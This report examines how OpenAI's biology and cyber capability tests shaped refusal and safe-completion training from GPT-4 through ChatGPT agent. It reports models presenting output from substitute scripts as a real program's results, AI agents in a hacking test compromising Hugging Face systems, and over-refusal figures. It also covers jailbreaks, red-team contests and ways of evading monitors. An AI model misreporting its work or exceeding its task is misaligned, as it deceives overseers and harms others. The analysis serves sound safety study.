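# How biological and cyber capability results changed refusal and safe-completion training

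## Capability tests and safety training: how one can change the other

Companies that build large language models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do great harm, especially in biology, chemistry and computer intrusion. They also train their models to refuse some requests and to give less detail in answering others. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, long had little reason to connect the two. In the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), its policy on severe risks, the company still judged that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, though it expected that to change soon. New kinds of safety training followed, first for biology and then for cybersecurity. This sequence alone doesn't establish how far the test results caused the new training, because companies retrain their models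 constantly and for many reasons.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. It can then continue a chemistry lecture or a ransom note equally well, but it has no consistent way of responding to users. Further training, called post-training, gives it one, usually in two stages.

The first is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with the answers they want, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it produces similar answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual mix: some examples show refusals, such as declining to explain how to make a bioweapon, and others show harmless help. Because the model learns by imitation, its behavior depends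 heavily on what the examples cover.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grades can come from people comparing answers or from an AI grader that applies written principles. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through safety rules before it answers, uses an AI grader of this kind.

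To train refusals, developers sort the training requests into harmful and acceptable ones. The model gets a high reward for declining harmful requests and complying with acceptable ones, and a low reward for doing the opposite. After enough examples, it learns a boundary between the two, which it also applies to new requests. If the rewards favour caution too heavily, the model starts declining legitimate questions or diluting its answers to them, a fault known as over-refusal.

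Safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, so a little further fine-tuning can undo the training. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round the refusals, can also bypass it. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they gather prompts that have fooled the model and train on those too. Because the capability remains, developers can also measure it on a helpful-only model, a version of the same system trained without refusals.

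### Requests that could serve either side

The scoring rule works only if someone can sort the requests, and many of the important ones are hard to sort. For example, a student might ask why a bacteriophage, a virus that infects only bacteria, keeps giving poor yields in a teaching laboratory. The answer would help the class, but troubleshooting a failed virus culture is also a skill that someone trying to make a dangerous virus may lack. Similarly, an administrator might paste in the code of a login page and ask whether an outsider could exploit a flaw in it. She needs to know whether to take the site down tonight, but an intruder could send the same code with the same question.

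These requests are dual-use, meaning the same words could come from someone doing legitimate work or someone planning an attack, and the model cannot tell which. If developers label such a request harmful, the model fails the student and the administrator, but if they label it acceptable, the model also helps anyone else who asks. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI decided that for the general public, the model should offer high-level insight that supports expert understanding but withhold step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting that a novice could misuse. The safe-completion method, introduced with GPT-5 two months later, used a similar idea in training by basing the reward on the model's answer instead of on how the request was classified.

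### What the tests measure

Uplift is how much better someone does a harmful task with a model than with the other resources available to them. The term "uplift results" covers three different kinds of evidence, but only controlled trials with people measure uplift directly.

Benchmark scores, which measure performance on a fixed set of questions or tasks, are the easiest results to produce. OpenAI runs its benchmarks on a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. Its biology questions cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include topics such as laboratory troubleshooting. For each automated test, the company sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that signals possible danger. Because the tests are automatic, OpenAI can repeat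 them on every new model, and they are good for showing that one model is stronger than the last.

Capability tests are a much better measure of what a model can do than of what a person could do with its help. A high score in troubleshooting shows that the model can give the right answer when a specialist has framed the question. A beginner may not know what to ask, may not spot a wrong answer, and may lack the manual skill to carry out the procedure. Scores can also be too high if the test questions have leaked into the training data, or too low if testers fail to draw out an ability the model has. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability. Cybersecurity tests are more direct evidence of potential harm, because the model can do the job itself. An exploit that runs on a test machine is a working exploit, even if a real target also has defenders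 watching it.

Expert judgement can catch some of what fixed tests miss. Specialists question the model at length, or have it attack a realistic target, and assess how much help it would be. They can follow up a strange answer and notice a danger that no test question covers. But an expert in virology has to imagine what a novice would make of the same conversation, and it is not clear that people do this well. The right expertise is also scarce. OpenAI found that most people skilled at getting past a model's safeguards cannot tell whether a biological answer is dangerous, while most biologists have little experience of getting past safeguards. It pairs the two groups for its most sophisticated tests.

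In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without the model, then compare how the two groups do. Because nobody can run such a trial on a real weapon, participants work on harmless stand-ins. In June 2025 OpenAI said it was still investing in laboratory studies of this kind with novices, and was putting safeguards in place meanwhile. A good trial comes closest to measuring whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but volunteers may not perform as terrorists would, the stand-in may be easier or harder than the real task, and a small trial that finds no difference may have had too few people to detect one. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the laboratory work ends.

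None of these kinds of results gives the probability that someone will attempt an attack. OpenAI concedes that its biology assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how a person would obtain a weapon, and that they cannot definitively predict real-world misuse.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to turn such evidence into decisions. In the first version, published in December 2023, OpenAI (2023) graded models low, medium, high or critical in each category of risk, both without safeguards (the pre-mitigation score) and with them (the post-mitigation score). Fortune (2025) reported that, under that version, OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk.

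Refusal training could lower the second score, which governed release, because a model that declined to answer the test questions did badly on the test. In the second version, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI stopped re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model and called the practice "flawed". The criticism is fair, because a model's refusal to answer a plainly worded exam question is weak evidence of how it will respond to an attacker with a good jailbreak. OpenAI now rates capability on the model without refusals and examines each safeguard separately.

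OpenAI also dropped the two lower grades. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the remaining two, High and Critical, as thresholds tied to specific commitments. They apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI is concerned with harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

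| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, makes a regulated or new one without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The model finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
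| What OpenAI must do | Put sufficient safeguards against misuse in place before outside release, and secure the model; for cybersecurity, also guard against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal use | Have sufficient safeguards during development too, whatever the plans for release; halt further development until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard |

The two High definitions require different evidence. The biological one compares a person with the model to the same person without it. This is uplift in the strict sense, and a benchmark can measure it only indirectly. Even a trial is an imperfect test, because its control group would normally have today's internet rather than the tools of 2021. The cyber definition concerns what the model can automate, and a demanding technical test comes much closer to measuring that.

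No score triggers a rating by itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the benchmarks with any other evidence and can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study. It then recommends a rating and judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework sets no numerical threshold for what is sufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the document is not much of a commitment because it states no level of assurance. The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than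 that developer.

OpenAI has kept the thresholds through several additions to its safety policies. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its duties under Californian and European law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own practice. In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any model reached Critical. It had not yet done so by 18 August 2026, when a model called Astra was possibly at that level in cybersecurity and OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated the model Critical on the same two alternative conditions as in the 2025 text. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report of 17 November on a later release, still includes assessments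 for High and Critical.

### Training as one safeguard among several

Once a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer must have sufficient safeguards, and refusal training is only one way to help meet that requirement. OpenAI lists three claims it could make about malicious users, and requires that one or more of them cover every plausible route to severe harm. The first is that users cannot get the dangerous help from the model, which refusals and the removal of hazardous material from the training data both support. The second is that monitoring will catch misuse in time, and the third is that the people with access are trustworthy.

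Monitoring happens outside the model. In the system OpenAI described in June 2025, automated monitors watch for suspicious biological activity and block answers that look unsafe. Human reviewers examine some cases, and the company can suspend the account or, in egregious cases, notify the police. Restricted access takes effect earlier, through identity checks or programmes that give vetted institutions a more helpful model than the public gets.

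Developers combine these layers because they fail in different cases. A jailbreak may get past the model's refusals but still trigger the monitor. The Frontier Model Forum warns that someone may evade the monitor by splitting a project into innocent-looking steps across several accounts. Monitors also block legitimate scientific queries by mistake. The layers can also work together. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

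An alarming test result may therefore not change the training. OpenAI significantly strengthened its system-level monitors with GPT-5.6, whereas with Astra it invested further in the model's own refusals. When a result does affect the training, it is because people decide to change something. They may rewrite the policy on what the model should withhold, add requests like those the model scored well on, change how the grader marks an answer, or train on new jailbreaks. Four questions help to judge whether a given test result led to a given change.

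1. **Did the result come before the change?** An effect cannot precede its cause, but the official rating may be the wrong date to use. OpenAI's rule is to start on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal decision. It had already given early versions of its biology safeguards to o3, a model it rated below High. In such a case the cause could be a forecast from earlier scores.

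2. **Does the developer name it as a reason?** A sentence that ties one finding to one change in training is worth far more than a general remark about rising capabilities. Even then it is the company's own account, and companies like their decisions to look orderly.

3. **Did the tested risk shape the content of the training?** If a model does well at laboratory troubleshooting and the next round of training is full of troubleshooting requests, coincidence is a poor explanation. A general improvement in refusals on every subject could have happened whatever the biology tests had found.

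4. **Was there another sufficient reason?** New jailbreaks, complaints about over-refusal, a law or an accident can each prompt retraining. In August 2026 OpenAI gave two grounds for the added urgency of its safeguards work: the early evidence about Astra, and an incident in which AI agents running a hacking test had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If either would have been enough alone, the order of events cannot tell them apart.

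## 2023 to February 2025: general refusal training and the first biological warnings

OpenAI was already using some experts' findings to train refusals when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how more than 50 specialists, some of them in biological risk and cybersecurity, tried to get harmful answers from the model. When one prompt asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home, an early version wrote out the steps. OpenAI then collected more training data on such requests, and the released version refused. This example concerns chemistry, and OpenAI published it without a refusal rate. The testers had shown what the model would write, but nobody had measured whether the answer would help someone who could already search the internet.

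### Outright refusal in GPT-4

The rest of GPT-4's safety training was general. Training on human ratings had left the model answering some harmful requests and refusing some innocent ones, partly because the raters' instructions were too vague. OpenAI therefore added an automatic grader, a version of GPT-4 that used a human-written rubric to sort answers into four classes: a refusal in the right style, a refusal in the wrong style (such as an evasive or rambling one), disallowed content, and a safe answer that was not a refusal. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing one set of requests, which sought harmful content, and for answering another set known to be safe. A dual-use question, such as the student's about poor bacteriophage yields, does not clearly belong in either set.

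*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), a later OpenAI paper on this kind of grading, includes examples of the refusals the company wanted. For a question about making a bomb, the ideal reply is a one-sentence apology. The paper applies the label "Bad Judgy Refusal" to a longer reply, which explains that the model does not want to give information about dangerous weapons and then offers other help. The short reply avoids lecturing but gives a legitimate user no help.

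The rule for wrongdoing depended on what the user was asking for. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) shows o1, a later model, applying it in a sample of its reasoning. A user asks, in a simple cipher, how to take untraceable payments for an adult website so that the police cannot find him. The model decodes the message, identifies a request for "instructions or advice that facilitate wrongdoing", and refuses in one line. Its reasoning does not address whether a general answer about payment methods would do harm. OpenAI rewrote this policy in 2025 for GPT-5.

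After this training, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive subjects, such as medical advice, 29% more often. Neither figure is broken down by subject, so they don't show how the model handled biology. Jailbreaks still worked, and OpenAI recommended monitoring for abuse alongside the training.

### The January 2024 study

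Ten months after the release, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a controlled trial of whether GPT-4 gave people biological uplift. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet plus GPT-4. Everyone attempted five written research tasks, one for each stage from the idea for a weapon to its release. Specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific based each task on a different organism and process, so that nobody would learn how to make any one weapon. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

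| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version without refusals | Standard version |
| Average gain in accuracy (10-point scale) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Average gain in completeness (10-point scale) | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Conversations containing a refusal or technical error (rough count) | 1% | 10% |

None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing many outcomes, though it noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant had it been the only outcome tested. GPT-4 did not save participants time either. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might overstate the finding, and the objection is reasonable. With about 25 people in each arm, the trial could detect only very large effects. OpenAI pointed out that the usual significance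 tests are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas here missing a danger could do far more harm.

The experts gained more than the students, but they used a version that did not refuse, while the students used the standard model and spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get round its safeguards. The students may have gained less because they knew less biology or because the refusals got in their way, and the study's design makes it impossible to separate the two effects. OpenAI avoided strong conclusions from the comparison for a different reason, which was that its students were older and better educated than it had intended.

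OpenAI reported no change to GPT-4's training as a result of the study, which it had meant as a prototype "tripwire", a test that would signal the need for caution. It mainly concluded that it needed better tests and a way to decide how much uplift is too much. The researchers also learned that dangerous protocols and troubleshooting tips were easier to find online than they had expected. This weakened the case for stricter refusals because it suggested that laboratory access and practical skill were the more likely bottlenecks.

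### Deliberative alignment

The biggest change to refusal training in this period came with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. It trained them with deliberative alignment and later used the method on o3. OpenAI presented it as a remedy for two general faults in earlier models. Those models had to answer without time to reason through borderline cases. They also were not trained on the safety rules directly. Developers used the rules only to label examples, so the models had to infer the policy from the labels.

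The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It takes requests sorted by safety category and adds the relevant part of its written safety specification to each prompt. The model writes out reasoning that consults the specification, then an answer.
3. A judge model, which also has the specification, scores the results, and OpenAI filters out the poor ones.
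4. OpenAI deletes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, reasoning and answers that remain. The model now has to produce reasoning that refers to rules it cannot see, so it learns the rules themselves.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers further requests and the same judge provides the reward.

The method doesn't require people to write or label the answers by hand. In principle, a company can tighten its rules on virology by rewriting that part of the specification and generating new training examples from it. OpenAI also said the method let it draw finer distinctions between complying, refusing and "safe completion", a term it already used eight months before GPT-5.

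The results on general safety tests were strong. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the safety report released with o1-preview in September 2024, compares that model with GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training. o1-preview scored 0.84 and GPT-4o scored 0.22 on StrongREJECT, a test of known jailbreaks, when scored against the most effective tenth of them. Over-refusal also fell. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, o1-preview answered 98% and GPT-4o answered 92%. Because these comparisons are between different models, they do not separate the effect of the new training from that of better reasoning.

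Attacks by people gave more mixed results. In a public jailbreaking contest that OpenAI ran with the security company Gray Swan, 6% of attempts to get harmful text out of o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI (2024) attributed the higher rate to o1's longer and more detailed answers once an attacker had got past its refusals. In a second contest, in January 2025, o1 did better than GPT-4o.

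None of these results shows whether the model had become better at handling biology. In the September report, the detailed breakdown of OpenAI's standard refusal test covers harassment, sexual content, extremism, hate, illicit activity, personal data, regulated advice and self-harm, but has no separate biological category.

### The Medium ratings for o1 and o3-mini

OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk because it judged that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Biologists compared model answers to questions about weapons with a human expert's answers. On accuracy, they preferred the answers from a version of o1-preview without refusals 72% of the time, against 51.5% for GPT-4o. Six other biologists used o1-preview for a week, and all found it significantly more useful than the internet alone,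 though the exercise had no control group. OpenAI concluded that the model did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because it could not replace hands-on laboratory skill.

Some of the outside testers' findings cast some doubt on that conclusion. They reported that o1-preview could explain laboratory protocols thoroughly enough for a novice to follow. They also found that it refused dual-use requests inconsistently, including one about creating a virus that could infect humans. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions the evidence for ruling out help to novices, since OpenAI was still developing a hands-on laboratory test when it released the model. The post also points out that a Medium rating had few consequences, because OpenAI had made no special commitments for that level.

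OpenAI nevertheless changed its refusals. In its December 2024 safety report on the full o1, which was again rated Medium, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its safeguards with a focus on CBRN and persuasion "given these risks recently rose to Medium". For CBRN, it had developed "new refusal policies and test-time strategies" to address proliferation. This is OpenAI's clearest statement from the period linking a biological rating to a change in how models refuse. But the company did not publish the policies, explain the test-time strategies or compare the model's biological refusals before and after the change.

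The scores in the same report are weak evidence of what the change achieved. The blogger thezvi complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had largely tested something other than the model it released. OpenAI described the version in its capability tests as near-final.

OpenAI again gave a Medium rating to o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model released on 31 January 2025, and repeated that the models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats. It changed its explanation slightly, now saying that the models could not "yet" replace laboratory skills. OpenAI (2025) said that deliberative alignment had required a new format for its refusal policies and new safety data, and that it had added refusals for political persuasion. The safeguards it listed as new for o3-mini itself were monitoring, better classifiers, investigations and the study of future threats, and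 did not include refusal training.

There is some evidence that the reasoning models refused more often in practice. Testers wrote prompts they expected to produce harmful answers, and GPT-4o refused 34% of the queries, o3-mini 56% and o1 63.5%. About 14% of the conversations concerned bioterrorism, and about as many concerned hacking. OpenAI cautioned that not every query deserved a refusal, and it gave no separate refusal rate for biology.

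### The deep research warning

Within 25 days of the o3-mini report, OpenAI's assessment of the risk from novices had changed. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers deep research, an agent built on an early version of o3 that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI again rated it Medium for biology, but said several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That would take them over the High threshold, and OpenAI expected this to happen soon.

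OpenAI did not say which tests had persuaded it, and its published scores were mixed, so the warning was a judgement about the trend as well as current scores. On multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the version of deep research without the final safety training scored 62%, about 21 percentage points above GPT-4o and well above the average human score. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the best deep research result was 28%, compared with 42% for the median scientist with a doctorate.

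The section on safeguards seems at first to connect these findings to training. OpenAI wrote that the reasoning models had shown "meaningful capability increases", and that it had strengthened its safeguards "in response to these increases" and to the Medium ratings. But the increases in question came from reasoning in general and were not specific to biology. The list that follows includes:

- filtering of harmful material from the training data
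- deliberative alignment
- a new refusal behaviour for political persuasion
- monitoring for CBRN, persuasion and serious cyber threats
- stronger security and better detection of misuse
- study of the risk that models might copy or improve themselves

For deep research, OpenAI names only one refusal behaviour as new, and it concerns politics. But the report on o3-mini, an earlier model, had already included that behaviour in nearly the same sentence, along with much of the same list. Results from deep research therefore cannot have caused the measures that appear in both reports.

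For deep research's safety training, OpenAI reused the safety data from o1 and added new data for browsing, much of it to protect the model against malicious instructions hidden in web pages. OpenAI also updated some policies and trained the model further to refuse disallowed content, out of concern that web research could produce unusually detailed guidance on violent or dangerous activities. As an example, it described a tester who had used the model to find the communication channels of a group known for promoting violence. This is a documented case of testing followed by more refusal training, but the example concerns extremism rather than biological or cyber risks.

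Deep research was no stricter than o1 overall. It gave safe answers 97% of the time on the standard test of disallowed requests, compared with 99% for o1, and complied with 86% of harmless requests, compared with 79% for o1.

Before safety training, the model scored above 20% on every stage of the long-form questions about creating a biological threat. Afterwards it refused reliably, and scored zero on the questions about physically obtaining, producing and releasing an agent. But the released version still scored 55% on the virology troubleshooting questions, only seven points lower than before safety training. Such questions are dual-use, so a policy based on recognising openly harmful requests could leave much of the worrying capability available.

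### How well the ratings explain the training

The timing of the o1 case supports the view that capability results changed refusal training. OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium in September 2024 and reported the new CBRN refusal policies in December, though it may have begun work on them earlier, when the first scores came in. It gave the rating as its reason, and the policies' stated purpose, preventing proliferation, matches the risk it had tested. But without the text of the policies or examples of the training requests, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI targeted the skills on which o1-preview had done well or widened an existing ban on weapons questions. The testers' discovery of inconsistent refusals could also have been enough to prompt new policies, whatever the rating. The framework did not require the change, because OpenAI could release a Medium model without it.

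The evidence that biology results changed refusal training is much weaker for deep research. Its reused safety data and most of the listed safeguards came before the warning, and OpenAI did not link any biological refusal training to it. Jailbreaks, over-refusal and the cost of hand-labelled data gave OpenAI enough reason to want deliberative alignment, the main training method on the list, even without rising biology scores.

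OpenAI said it was "intensifying" its investment in safeguards because it expected a model to reach its High risk threshold, but it did not yet say whether it would invest in refusal training, monitoring or access restrictions.

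## April to July 2025: refusal training aimed at biology in o3 and ChatGPT agent

By April 2025 OpenAI was addressing biology separately when it described its refusal training. On 16 April OpenAI (2025) released o3, the finished version of the model behind deep research, and a smaller model, o4-mini. In its safety report on the two models, the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI rated both below High but described a change to their post-training that applied only to biological requests. In July it treated another model, ChatGPT agent, as High and published the rules it had used for that model's biology training.

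### The biology tests

OpenAI gave o3 and ChatGPT agent the same four automated biology tests. It ran them on helpful-only versions as well as on versions close to release, and in some cases let the model browse the web.

| Test | What the model has to do | Human scores | o3's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | Write answers about the five stages from the idea for a weapon to its release | None given | Helpful-only version above 20% at every stage; release version refused all operational planning steps |
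| Virology troubleshooting | Answer 350 multiple-choice questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong | 40% (average) | Above 40% |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | Explain how to repair 108 laboratory procedures that contain a serious error | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) | 43% for the helpful-only version with browsing; below 42% for the others |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that rarely gets written down | 63% (expert at the 80th percentile), 80% (expert consensus) | Between 63% and 80% |

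The third test is probably the most realistic. Each question describes a common published procedure with a mistake in it and the bad laboratory result that followed, and the model has to work out how to fix the procedure. FutureHouse, a research organisation, wrote the questions as multiple choice, and OpenAI removed the options. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test to provide the human scores.

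The fourth test covers knowledge that people usually get from colleagues or from their own failures. An outsider would have to track down the people who wrote the relevant papers to answer some of the questions. OpenAI created the test with Gryphon Scientific and never published it, so the answers could not have leaked into the training data.

o3 did much better when it could choose from a list than when it had to find the fault unaided. Its one result above the median expert on ProtocolQA did not last, either. By July OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave a lower figure for the same model, after the company had done more to exclude answers that the model might have picked up online. In August the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on two models that anyone can download, still showed o3 as the best of the models compared on both the virology and the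 ProtocolQA questions, and still below the median expert on the latter.

The human scores are useful for scale, but they did not determine the rating. GPT-4o had also beaten the 40% average in virology, though OpenAI never considered it dangerous. Every model shown except o3-mini had passed the 63% mark on tacit knowledge. OpenAI did not publish its indicative thresholds next to these results.

The human scores also include none from novices, the people the High threshold concerns. Someone with little training would presumably score far below 42% on ProtocolQA, so a model that falls short of the median expert could still help them a lot. OpenAI concluded that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, and repeated its February warning that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices.

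### What OpenAI changed in o3

Because o3 was below High, the Preparedness Framework did not require a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which OpenAI explains why its protections are good enough for release. OpenAI still listed several protections, including post-training modified "to refuse high-risk biological requests while not refusing benign requests".

This wording is more specific than anything in the reports on o1 or deep research, because it describes refusal training for a single subject and explicitly mentions over-refusal in biology as a concern. But OpenAI did not say how it distinguished high-risk requests from benign ones. For example, a question about a failed virus culture, which o3 was good at answering, could have been classed as either.

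OpenAI published no measurement of this training's effect, and its general refusal tests for o3 have no biology category. The release version refused the operational planning steps in the long-form test, but deep research had already refused most questions of that kind. Across all subjects, o3 complied with 84% of harmless requests in OpenAI's standard test, compared with 86% for o1. This is a slight increase in over-refusal, but no evidence links it to biology.

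OpenAI tested the system-level monitor for biology more thoroughly. Testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological help and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. In a simulation, the monitor would have caught all but four of them, or 98.7%. The simulation did not include attackers who change tactics after a block, and OpenAI relied on human reviewers for those. The 309 conversations show that people with enough time could get past a model's own refusals, though OpenAI did not say which versions had produced the unsafe answers or how many attempts had failed.

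### The June 2025 plan

On 18 June OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that these would be "some of the successors" of o3. He was more worried about novices copying threats that experts already understood than about entirely new threats.

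The accompanying post, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, describes the intended training more fully than the o3 report. OpenAI planned to continue training models to refuse requests that were explicitly harmful or would enable a biological weapon. It promised that models would answer questions on dual-use subjects, such as virology, immunology and genetic engineering, at a high level and without actionable steps.

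Under this policy, a student with poor bacteriophage yields would get an explanation of what generally affects yield, but not a line-by-line diagnosis of her own procedure. OpenAI openly accepted this limitation, saying its default for the public would "intentionally err on the side of caution".

The post also shows that o3, which had early versions of these safeguards, had served as a trial run. OpenAI had used the experience to improve its technical systems and fix problems in its human review process. Biologists with master's degrees and doctorates had helped write and check OpenAI's evaluation data. The board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the approach.

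Heidecke told Axios that catching 99% of dangerous uses would not be enough, nor would a failure rate of one in 100,000: "We basically need, like, near perfection." That standard applied to detection and prevention as a whole, including human reviewers. Refusal training alone fell far short of it in the tests OpenAI published a month later.

### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model in the same family as o3, on 17 July 2025. It combines deep research's long web investigations with the ability to operate a browser and run code. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary.

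Scores on the automated tests had barely changed since April. With browsing, the helpful-only agent scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It had the highest model score on ProtocolQA but was below the median expert. On tacit knowledge it was still under the 80% consensus score, and on the long-form questions it exceeded 20% at every stage, as o3 had with browsing.

Eight staff members of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that supplied the virology questions, tried the helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They judged it roughly equal to o3, but better at tasks that depend on finding and combining many sources. They thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

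The clearest result in their favour comes from World-Class Biology, a very hard set of questions written by experienced biologists. The agent answered four out of ten correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had chosen those ten questions because they relied on searching the literature and because o3 usually got them wrong. Choosing questions that an older model fails tends to make a new model look good, and the gap was only two or three answers. The agent also failed on 15 hard questions from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which were likewise chosen because o3 usually failed them. It did worse than o3 on a few questions from two other sets, though the product had apparently changed during the testing and begun to answer after a single short period of reasoning.

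The agent's results on SecureBio's practical tasks were equally uneven. It designed DNA fragments almost perfectly. It partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen, and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. When it could not run a biological design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results, as o3 had also done. Two virologists who questioned the agent for about ten hours were struck by how much it could handle in one request, from background knowledge to experimental design and practical advice.

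OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It performed like a specialist when answering questions but less well when it had to operate tools. The experts saw substantial potential for uplift because the agent might compress days of research into minutes. However, they expected it to mainly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience.

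That finding doesn't neatly match the High threshold, because a graduate student with laboratory experience knows more than the novice in the definition. The experts thought an undergraduate with some biology would still lack the practical skill and judgement to use what the agent produced. Some of its mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts were more concerned about a resourceful novice who would persist through such setbacks.

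OpenAI said it based the rating on the trend in capability. It argued that each recent increase might look minor, but several together could carry a model over the threshold, and its earlier models had already been close. This reasoning addresses a real weakness in comparing each model only with the one before, because a series of small steps would then never change the rating. But it doesn't show where in the series the threshold lies, so it gives no particular reason to draw the line at ChatGPT agent rather than o3.

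### From a threat model to two training rules

OpenAI based the agent's biology training on a threat model, an account of who might misuse the system and how. It worked with outside experts to map the steps by which someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus and use it as a weapon. It marked a step as critical if an attacker could not skip it, several kinds of attacker would face it, and AI could be of central help. The analysis covered novices, as the High threshold requires, but the experts also persuaded OpenAI to guard against directly helping specialists who work with known threats.

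From this work OpenAI derived a taxonomy with three main categories of biological content.

| Category | What it covers | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders | Refuse |
| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that would meaningfully advance the design, modification, growth, stabilisation or use of a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine or a medicine | Withhold detailed, actionable assistance |
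| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations and overviews that would not directly equip anyone for laboratory work or genetic engineering | Answer |

OpenAI trained the model to refuse every request for help with weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable assistance on dual-use topics.

The first rule requires the model to recognise what someone is asking for, as in earlier refusal training, while the second limits what the answer may contain. An answer to the same question about growing a virus could be high-risk or low-risk, depending on how detailed it was, and the trained model should give the low-risk one. OpenAI extended this idea in August with safe completions for GPT-5.

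The second category is so broad that, read literally, it would cover even the student's question about her harmless virus, because a bacteriophage is a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledged that its policy leaned towards caution and that the model was more likely to refuse benign questions than to provide dangerous detail. Expert testers flagged 25 cases in which the agent seemed too conservative in safe biological conversations. OpenAI was also building a trusted access programme that would give vetted users detailed dual-use answers but no help with weaponization.

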